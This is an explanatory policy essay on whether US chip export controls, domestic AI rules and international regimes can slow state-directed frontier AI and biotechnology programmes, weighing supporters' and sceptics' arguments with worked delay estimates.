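# Can export controls and domestic regulation constrain state-directed frontier AI and biotechnology?

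## What is being constrained, and with what tools

Governments limit advanced technology mainly through two legal tools. Export controls forbid sellers from sending listed goods, software, technology or services to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. Domestic regulation sets duties for developers at home, such as filing, testing and reporting, and enforces them with fines or loss of market access. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips from China, while the European Union and others have written rules for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Older rules of both kinds cover biotechnology, much of which is dual-use, meaning that the same fermenters, microbes and skills can be used for medicine or weapons.

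Export controls and domestic regulation work most simply on companies. The question here is how far they can constrain development by a well-resourced state, or by a company that a state funds, steers or shields.

A state is harder to constrain than a company for four reasons. First, it writes its own laws, so it can exempt its own projects or change the rules. Second, it can keep work secret, and a reporting duty does little if nobody outside knows there is anything to report. Third, it can fund projects that make no profit. A fine or a higher chip price stops a company once the project becomes unprofitable, but a ministry that pays a fine to its own treasury only moves public money between accounts. Fourth, it can give one project priority for scarce inputs, so a shortage that hurts the country's AI industry as a whole may not affect the government's top project. A state can still be constrained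 when it needs a machine that nobody in the country knows how to build, because it has to find a foreign seller.

### Three forms of state direction

A government may run a programme itself, with its own staff and laboratories, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. This arrangement is the most secretive and the least constrained by domestic regulation, although the laboratory still has to acquire its equipment. The government may instead fund work by others through university grants, defence contracts or subsidies, such as those China has paid to chipmakers through a national fund since 2014 and the United States through the CHIPS Act of 2022. Recipients keep accounts and hire openly, so regulators can enforce rules against them, but the state bears part of their commercial risk. Or the government may steer a private firm through orders, contracts, licences or priority access to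 inputs, while the firm still gets most of its money from customers and investors.

Most of the evidence on AI concerns private Chinese companies, not state laboratories. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and ByteDance are internet groups. It is hard to establish from outside how closely Beijing steers each of them. Researchers can study these companies because they release models and buy or rent computing power commercially. Military and intelligence laboratories leave far fewer traces, so findings about Alibaba can be applied to a secret state programme only with some care. Such a programme would probably run short of chips later than Alibaba, because it could claim them first, but it might also use them less well. Public evidence does not show which effect is larger.

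The United States also directs private firms. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a US developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the administration's reason was that the models' cyber capabilities, together with a reported way around their safeguards, could endanger national security in foreign hands. The export control worked as an order to a domestic company, and its effects fell largely on allies. Export controls and domestic regulation can therefore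 overlap, and a government can decide who may use a private firm's model without owning a stake in the firm.

### How an export control works

The US chip rules are the main example because they matter most in the dispute over China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Exporters start by checking a list that gives each type of controlled good a code, such as 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers and servers that contain them. Related entries cover software and technical know-how.

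Whether a given chip falls under the code depends on a performance threshold. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), for which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts these as two operations. The term b is the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. If a chip can handle several lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts, excluding any speed gained by skipping zeros. The H100, released in 2022 by Nvidia, the dominant US chip designer, performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16,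 or roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

Under the original October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were essentially its restricted chips with slower links (the H800 also lost some high-precision performance). A revision a year later covered both. The 2025 criteria set out by Del Sozzo and colleagues cover any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, reaches 5.92. The density test stops a designer from splitting one restricted chip into several small permitted ones. A second tier covers some chips below these limits, and one part of it starts at a TPP of 2,400.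 Sellers design chips to fall just under whatever limit applies, as Nvidia did with the H20, which is made mainly for export and has a TPP of about 2,370.

Above the threshold, the destination determines whether the exporter needs a licence and how officials will judge the application. They may presume approval, presume denial, or presume neither, which the rules call case-by-case review. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and for years applications to send it advanced chips faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a class that includes Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's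 order or take factory capacity from chips for US users. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of every shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Officials can still refuse an application that meets all these conditions. The Bureau expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

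Whether an export needs a licence depends on who the buyer is as well as where it is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered. Some exporters doubted that this still applied after later rule changes, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in May 2026 that it did. Under the January 2026 policy, an application to ship H200s to a Chinese company's site in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, while an application for the same company's site in Singapore oddly faces a presumption of denial.

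The headquarters test applies whether or not a state runs, funds or steers the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the reasoning in 2023, saying that Beijing seeks advanced chips and the AI models they make possible to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies, so any large Chinese buyer could give the state access to them. Separate end-use rules apply whoever the buyer is, for instance if the exporter knows the goods will go into certain supercomputers or into a factory for advanced chips in an embargoed country.

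Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, which would put them beyond ordinary US law. The foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made good under US licensing if particular US technology or software, or a plant or major equipment derived from them, was used to produce it. For advanced chips the rule applies worldwide, and the Bureau of Industry and Security kept that scope when it last revised the system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's effectiveness depends on chokepoints, which are inputs that few suppliers make, that are hard to replace, and whose sale the suppliers' governments can block. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to figures collected by the American Action Forum. In chipmaking equipment, the US share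 of value added was only 41 per cent in 2024, while Europe and Japan each had 24 per cent. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines for EUV lithography, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. The United States can therefore do much to restrict chips by itself, but it needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to help restrict the tools that make them.

The last tool is enforcement, which matters a great deal. Exporters must file an electronic record of every shipment of listed goods to China, with few exceptions, whatever its value. Wilful violations can bring prison, and the agency can put foreign firms on its Entity List, which cuts them off from US supply. But the law constrains sellers and those who pass the goods along. A ministry in Beijing that ends up with smuggled chips has broken no law that it recognises, and US prosecutors cannot reach it. After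 the sale, officials rely heavily on what the seller learned about its customer. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls depend on abilities they do not provide: checking a chip's end use after sale, spotting diversion through third countries, and stopping buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The American Action Forum likewise attributes continued smuggling mainly to enforcers' inability to track chips at scale.

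### The US rules in sequence

Washington built this system in pieces and took some of them down again.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools for China |
| October 2023 | Covers the A800 and H800, widens the group of countries and adds the headquarters test |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data, and extends US reach over foreign-made goods |
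| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and controls on the trained parameters (weights) of closed models |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Washington approves H200 sales to approved customers for a 25 per cent fee; the rule of January 2026 sets the terms for China |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips in data centres abroad, adds licences for five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

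The AI Diffusion Rule was the broadest of these controls and the shortest-lived. Companies generally had to comply by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells's *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but the Commerce Department abandoned the rule that month. The last entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is the first to control remote access, which means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre.

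Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward broader controls, though with fits and starts. The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with that trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip on sale in the United States with that of the best chip Nvidia could export under the controls. The ratio was 23.6 with the H20 as the export chip and fell to 3.54 with the H200. They calculate the same ratio for the 2022 rule, so by this measure the decision undid three years of tightening. But the measure is narrow because it compares single chips at their theoretical peak and leaves out smuggling. A country's total computing power also depends on how many chips it can get.

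### Domestic rules and international regimes

Domestic AI regulation mostly decides whom to cover by compute, the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also required reports above a compute threshold, both from developers and from cloud providers with very large clusters, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. Ansari observes that all three approaches rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three jurisdictions has an independent technical means of checking them. Companies with customers, auditors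 and a share price have reasons to report honestly, but a secret programme has none, even where the law covers it. The AI Act also exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes. Biotechnology has its own domestic rules, such as the US requirement that laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins register with the federal government and accept inspections.

Some international control regimes are groups of supplier states that coordinate their export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, has 42 members, who agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and the tools to make them. The Australia Group, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, does the same for chemical and biological goods, including pathogens, toxins and equipment such as fermenters. China belongs to neither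 group. Neither group makes binding law, so each member writes the lists into its own rules and makes its own licensing decisions. Both groups work by consensus, which is slow and allows Russia, a Wassenaar member, to block changes there.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, binds states directly and is the only instrument described here aimed at a state's own programme. Its parties, now the great majority of the world's states, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the treaty has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale, and talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Frontier AI has no counterpart to any of these regimes. Proposals exist, some modelled on nuclear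 inspection, but Ansari places them at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

### Five meanings of "constrain"

People who disagree about whether controls work are often measuring different effects. A control can *prevent* a programme, so that the state never gets the capability. It can *delay* the programme, in which case the control's value depends on what the other side does with the time. It can *cap the scale*, so that the state gets less of the capability than it wanted, such as one large training run instead of ten, or a model that can serve a ministry but not a whole economy. It can *increase the resources needed*, so that the same result takes more money, electricity or engineers' time. A rule can also *make the work safer*, through testing, containment and better security, without much changing the capability or when the state gets it.

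The distinctions matter more for a state than for a company. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that a buyer of the best chip in the United States got 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as a buyer of the H20, and 2.57 times as much as a buyer of the H200. Paying five times as much could end a company's project, but a government that has decided to have the capability may pay it. A cap on scale is similarly weak against a single priority project, though it could still constrain a state that wants AI throughout its army and economy. Export controls are barely aimed at safety, which is left to domestic regulation and to treaties where they exist.

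A control can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The American Action Forum concludes that CoCom delayed Soviet access to the technology but did not prevent it, though it doesn't estimate how long the delay was. An official who wanted a few more years' lead could call that a success, but it was a failure if the goal was to keep the technology out of Soviet hands for good. For AI chips, the Forum advises policymakers to treat controls as a way to slow China, not to stop it.

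There are four competing views on how much these tools can constrain a state. Supporters of export controls argue that a government that can neither make nor buy the best inputs will fall behind however much it spends, and that even a temporary lead is worth having. Sceptics answer that a determined state will get around the controls by smuggling or renting restricted inputs, finding substitutes and using what it has more efficiently, and that the controls will lead it to build up its own industry faster. Critics of domestic regulation argue that it binds the companies within its reach but not state programmes at home or abroad. Advocates of arms control hold that a state's own programme will be bound only by limits that rivals accept together and can verify.

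## The case that denying key inputs slows even rich states

Few supporters of export controls claim that the rules will keep advanced AI out of China for good. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, presents their case most fully and describes the controls as meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, largely agree but put more emphasis on chipmaking machines.

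Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, makes a narrower case. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he argued that controls on chipmaking tools had worked, but that controls on chips had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. He still held the first view in September 2026, when he said in an interview carried in The Tribune's *US chip curbs have sharply restrained China’s high-end AI chip production* that the curbs had been "highly effective" against China's domestic chip production.

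The US House's bipartisan Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party presses for the toughest rules. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, called for export-control legislation in the year-end defence bill in the committee's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026). Four days later, in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the new limits on remote access as a way to protect America's lead.

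### The argument as premises

1. Frontier AI needs very large amounts of compute, both to train models and to run them for many users.
2. A few firms in the United States and allied countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them.
3. A state cannot quickly buy or build a substitute, however much it spends.
4. Governments that deny a rival these chips and machines will therefore slow it down, whatever its budget.

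David Feith of the Hudson Institute testified in June 2026 that he expected compute to be decisive, even though China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government able to mobilise both. He reasoned that a lab with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments. Efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek's do not necessarily contradict this. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that reaching any given level of capability takes less compute over time, while exceeding the best existing level takes more. A country short of chips can therefore follow closely but not lead.

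RAND, a US research institute, went further in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), expecting Chinese models to match American ones that year while still seeing a large American advantage in total computing capacity. This supports the case for denying inputs, but only in a narrower form. If a follower can match the leader's models within months, denial mainly limits how widely the follower can use them, which may barely slow a single priority project.

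Miller expected TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to produce about 95 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2026, measured by computing power, and China to produce only a few per cent. China spent $385 billion on semiconductor imports in 2024, more than on any other imported good, including oil, according to congressional testimony by McGuire (2025).

But no single government controls the supply of these inputs. Germany's Zeiss makes the optics for lithography machines, and South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie warn that restrictions work only if every supplier country joins in, and that none wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. Allies also resent losing Chinese revenue while American firms may still sell China some advanced chips. Egan and Nie support the MATCH Act, a bill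 introduced in April 2026 that would ban firms from selling critical tools to advanced Chinese plants or servicing them there. If allies did not make enough progress towards matching rules within 150 days, Washington would either allow more time for talks or apply the foreign direct product rule to their firms' machines.

For a rich state, the most important premise is that money cannot quickly replace denied inputs, and China has tested it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, puts Chinese government spending on chips at well over $150 billion for 2014 to 2030. Yet Egan and Nie judged in April 2026 that China still could not produce advanced chips at scale. One reason is that so many things have to work. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* explains that making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines. Another reason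 is a shortage of experienced lithography engineers, which a bigger budget cannot fix in a year. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) cites an expert's estimate that ASML's machines need maintenance by the company about every six months. If ASML stopped providing it, Beijing would have to choose between using its few experienced engineers to keep old machines running and using them to develop new ones.

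Supporters also deny that the controls drove China to build its own chip industry. FDD notes that Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan a year later, well before the American controls took shape. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* adds that Beijing already expects Washington to cut off advanced chips at any time, so stricter rules would do little to strengthen its motive. The dates show that the controls did not start the effort, but not whether they sped it up, and Egan and Nie themselves write that the controls intensified it.

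### What Chinese executives have said

The most quoted evidence that money is not the limit comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. He said in a 2024 interview that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips. Early in 2025 Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by limiting inference (running a trained model for users) or making it more expensive. Miller links Wang's remark to DeepSeek restricting access to its models after releasing R1 that year, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) also argues that Chinese labs lack the compute to serve their models to the global public.

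Only Liang compared chips with money, and his company was unusual in having a hedge fund behind it. Wang discussed supply and cost but did not say that Tencent had all the capital it could use. Kyle Chan told the Select Committee in April 2026 that both export controls and limited capital restricted Chinese labs' access to compute, especially at start-ups. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the shortage might therefore ease if Beijing paid for more compute.

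A government that owns many chips may still lack usable compute. Miller cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been unused, and he suspects that poor management by state-owned telecoms companies and other state firms was partly to blame. He raises the possibility that the controls led such firms to buy chips for political reasons, but calls the evidence for this weak.

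### Why a leaky control can still work

The Select Committee on the CCP found in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) that China buys large volumes of advanced AI chips lawfully and obtains restricted ones through sophisticated smuggling networks. The committee recommends closing these gaps in the controls. Supporters think this is worthwhile because a smuggled chip is worth less to its buyer than one bought openly.

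FDD argues that smuggling cannot easily support the training of large models, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks and constantly exchange results. A lab needs a large and steady supply of matching hardware, but smugglers deliver small, irregular batches, often at a high markup and without warranties or updates. A lab may manage one training run this way and then struggle to repeat or enlarge it, because the next shipment rarely matches the last. Lenders and business partners who fear prosecution pull out, which raises costs further. Egan and Nie add that chips degrade or become obsolete within a few years, so a smuggling network has to keep replacing the chips it has delivered.

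FDD goes too far when it says that a black market proves the controls are working. High prices show that buyers want more chips than they can get legally, but the amount smuggled could still be large. FDD's argument also fits smuggling much better than remote access. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, rented chips sit in much larger clusters than China's home-made ones, so renting gives Chinese labs the kind of supply that FDD says black markets cannot. The November 2026 rule is therefore central to the supporters' case, but ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it.

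Since a state can pay the markup, the argument applies to it only where smugglers cannot supply enough matching chips at any price.

### How much delay a lost share of compute causes

ChinaTalk measures the effect of a control in months of compute delay: how much later a country's compute reaches a given level than it would have without the control. A simple formula gives a rough figure. Suppose that compute grows by a factor g each year and that a control removes a share s of it at one stroke. The country keeps 1 − s of its compute, and this remainder has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to get back to the old level. With ln as the natural logarithm, that takes:

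delay in months = 12 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. If the new rule removed all of it, the remaining two-thirds would have to grow by half to make up the loss. If compute triples every year, that takes 12 × ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 4.4 months. If it doubles every year, the delay is about 7 months. These growth rates are illustrative, not estimates for China.

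| Share of compute removed | Delay if compute triples each year | Delay if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |
| One third | 4.4 months | 7 months |
| Half | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 90 per cent | 25 months | 40 months |

A control has to remove most of a country's compute to cause a delay of years. The same cut causes a longer delay when compute is growing slowly.

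The formula holds the share removed constant. If the blocked source would have grown faster than the others, that share grows every year. This may be why ChinaTalk's fuller model gives a longer delay. In that model, blocking an additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The formula gives about 0.4 to 0.6 months for the same cut.

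Stockpiles and substitutes reduce the effect of export controls. A buyer who expects a control can delay the shortage by stocking up, and domestically made chips can fill part of the gap.

Controls on chipmaking machines need a different calculation because they mainly lower the growth rate. If they cut a country's growth from a factor of 3 a year to 2.5, the country would reach the level originally expected after one year about 2.4 months late, and the level expected after two years nearly five months late. This growing delay supports CNAS's view that machines matter more than chips in the long run.

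The formula also describes a whole country's compute, so it can overstate the delay to a project that the state gives priority for chips. Capability may also be delayed less than compute, since a follower can learn from the leader's models, for instance by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

### What the delay is for

Supporters disagree about how to use the months they gain. Some want to win outright. Dmitri Alperovitch (2026), chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the Select Committee that the United States is in a race and that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win it. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the original 2022 rules aimed to make the American advantage as large as possible.

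FDD is more concerned with defence. It wants to slow the Chinese military's use of AI for command, autonomous systems and target recognition, and to give the United States time to expand allied supply and deploy its own AI first. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, would also use the time to strengthen alliances and shape how governments manage AI.

Others hope to gain time to deal with the consequences of increasingly powerful AI. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues for cutting off China's imports of the older lithography machines it can still buy, in the hope of preserving the American compute advantage into the 2030s. Safety research could benefit from the extra time, but only if American developers did not use their whole lead to move faster.

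AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a different goal, which is to keep a fixed and favourable lead. Washington would tie the quality of the chips it exports to the quality of the chips China makes itself. This would allow more sales than trying to make the gap as wide as possible, so two supporters of controls can disagree over whether to approve the same shipment.

A lasting lead is the hardest goal for the controls to achieve. Sanders, who supports them, expects China eventually to build a fully domestic AI chip industry. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home. A seven-month delay could give a country valuable time to fix a known weakness in its cyber defences but do almost nothing to keep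 it ahead for decades.

### What would change supporters' minds

The case risks becoming impossible to refute. FDD treats late Chinese models as proof that controls work and smuggling as proof that they are having an effect, and CFR calls Huawei's weakness evidence of success. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the policy lacks well-defined measures of success, so commentators alternate between praising and condemning the controls.

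Some supporters of export controls have said what would make the controls fail, and the clearest case is China making its own advanced chips in volume. CNAS says Washington would then lose its most powerful source of leverage, and Brown says the chokepoint would stop being an effective tool if China could make as many chips as it wanted with its own supply chain. A working prototype of an EUV machine would not be enough, because the test is how many good chips Chinese factories produce.

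Miller names other uncertainties that could change the conclusion. If Chinese firms could smuggle in millions of chips every year, limits on domestic production would matter much less. Vast compute could also become less necessary if most of AI's economic value came from specialised products that need less computing power than general-purpose models. The controls might then work as intended but deny China little that it needed.

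CSIS estimated that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but argued that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough of its own. That test is more relevant to state-directed development. If Beijing gathered enough chips in one favoured laboratory to train frontier models on time, denying China chips would have failed to slow its most important project, even if the rest of its AI industry remained years behind.

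## The case that a determined state gets round the controls

Most sceptics of export controls accept that the rules have harmed China to some extent. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell) accepts that the controls set back Chinese chip development, and supports keeping the most advanced technology from Beijing. But it expects the setback to be short-lived because the Chinese government has made self-sufficiency a national effort. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, also argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) goes further and supports selling China more chips.

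Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the best-known holder of this view and has the most to gain from it. He has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Howell, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, is a trade lawyer who specialises in the chip industry.

Chinese state media also have an interest in presenting the controls as ineffective. When Washington restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cited Chinese experts who said that such moves would not curb the country's steady progress in AI. But Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

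### Four claims that are often run together

The simplest claim is that restricted goods still arrive through evasion. According to a CSIS paper, factories make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them easily. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million chiplets for its Ascend AI processors, enough for about a million of the model that uses two chiplets. Chatham House compares chip smuggling to the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers reportedly helped to expand despite export controls.

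Evasion defeats a control only if goods keep arriving in quantities that matter to the buyer's project. The CSIS paper concedes that this is much harder with chipmaking machines, which are heavy, come in small lots and are difficult to install and maintain. Evasion is therefore a weak argument against the machine controls that CNAS considers most important.

*Substitution* means that the state gets its own industry to build what it can no longer buy. Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and by 2024 the company was selling products with advanced chips again. Its Pura 70 phones contained 33 Chinese components and only 5 foreign ones. A CSIS paper argues that "nearly as good" is enough if Chinese products meet the country's needs and earn money to develop the next generation. The chips can also be less efficient, because state-subsidised electricity makes them affordable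 to run.

Huang said in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025) that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 per cent. If growth elsewhere were 25 per cent, China's industry would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year relative to the rest (2/1.25) and would close a tenfold gap in about 4.9 years (ln 10 / ln 1.6). But doubling gets harder as an industry grows, and the controls on chipmaking machines are meant to slow this growth.

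Substitution works only if China can make good enough chips itself, in large enough numbers. In a December 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, cited evidence that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. If so, the chips Huawei obtained through shell companies are evidence of evasion, and a sceptic of the controls who also lists them as proof of Chinese manufacturing is counting them twice.

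The *efficiency* claim is that engineers can do more with fewer or weaker chips. Chatham House credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data (training material that a model generates), and Brookings says that the Chinese developer Zhipu built a strong coding model entirely on Chinese chips. But efficiency undermines a control only if it helps the side with fewer chips more, because otherwise a lab with more chips can adopt the same methods and stay ahead. Chatham House partly answers this by arguing that smaller models are good enough for many uses, so a country can gain a great deal by spreading them quickly through its economy. This would help a state that wants AI in ordinary firms more than one that wants the most capable model. Some of the apparent efficiency may also be evasion, since US officials have claimed that DeepSeek trained models on Nvidia's export-banned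 Blackwell chips.

The most ambitious claim is that export controls *backfire*, leaving the rival stronger than open sales would have. Huang's example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. He says that policies meant to isolate Huawei left it with a billion phone users to itself, which gave it the scale to export its equipment across the developing world. In December 2026 he told Congress that the United States must not repeat that mistake with AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. According to the CSIS paper, Beijing used to concentrate on chip manufacturing because it assumed it could keep buying Western technology, but it now puts massive resources into research as well. Western chipmakers also lose revenue that would have paid for their own research.

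The backfire claim is true only if the controls make China do more than it would have done anyway, and the extra effort is worth more than what the controls deny it. The claim also conflicts with the argument that China can evade the controls. If Chinese labs could get all the Nvidia chips they wanted through smugglers, they would have little reason to buy Huawei's, and the controls would not create a protected market.

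The best reply to the backfire claim is FDD's point that China set up its national chip fund in 2014, well before the controls. The CSIS paper partly concedes this when it describes Beijing as "doubling down" on existing subsidies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so competes with Chinese labs, wrote in January 2026 that China would build its own chip industry whatever Washington did, and that selling it chips only gave it a boost in the meantime.

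This reply addresses political will better than it addresses market demand. A state fund can pay for a factory, but the factory still needs customers. Before 2022, Alibaba and ByteDance could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to try Huawei's. The controls gave them a reason to, which plausibly sped up China's effort, though nobody has shown by how much.

### Selling older chips instead

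People who accept the backfire claim tend to favour managed sales, in which Washington would permit a chip that is better than anything Huawei sells but a generation behind what American labs use. Chinese developers would prefer it, partly because it runs CUDA, Nvidia's widely used software platform. Huawei would lose orders, along with the money and customer feedback it needs to improve. Nvidia would have more money for research, and Washington could still cut off supply later. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, likened the approach to a drug dealer getting a customer hooked, as The Korea Times reports.

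Managed sales of American chips slow China's chip industry only if those chips replace Chinese ones. If demand is so high that Huawei can sell every chip it makes, the imports only add to China's total compute.

The rival policy also includes investment at home. The CSIS paper calls for much more public money for chip research and for training engineers, but not for selling China more chips. Chatham House would add other controls, such as compute thresholds, limits on who can query advanced models and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers. Many people who share Huang's doubts about the controls therefore do not support his remedy.

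In December 2025 the Trump administration applied the managed-sales argument when it allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have concluded that these sales could slow China's push for chip independence while the newest chips stayed out of reach. A month earlier the administration had blocked sales of the B30A, a weakened version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

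Officials also considered Huawei's progress. A letter from the House Select Committee on China quotes a press report that officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to perform as well as a comparable Blackwell system and expected Huawei's production to rise sharply. The committee objected that Huawei gets such results by linking ever more of its weaker chips together. If the officials were right, the H200 gives Chinese labs little that they could not soon get at home, but the committee's objection implies that it gives them a good deal.

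Other motives may also have mattered. Huang met Trump and Republican senators days before the decision (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*), which also followed trade talks with Beijing.

The Brookings article supports looser controls only if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks) is not close. If it were, even a few years' delay might give the United States a permanent lead, and a blockade could make sense. The article judged in February 2026 that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". Four months later, Washington restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models because of their cyber capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement.

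### Beijing's reluctance to buy

Managed sales work only if China buys the chips, and Beijing has often been reluctant. In August 2025 Chinese regulators steered state-backed bodies and infrastructure projects away from Nvidia's H20, and many contracts fell through, according to Tom's Hardware. The National (2025) cites media reports that China blocked H20 imports while it investigated alleged backdoors, which Nvidia says its chips do not have. After the H200 decision, Chinese officials considered letting companies import American chips only if they also bought Chinese ones.

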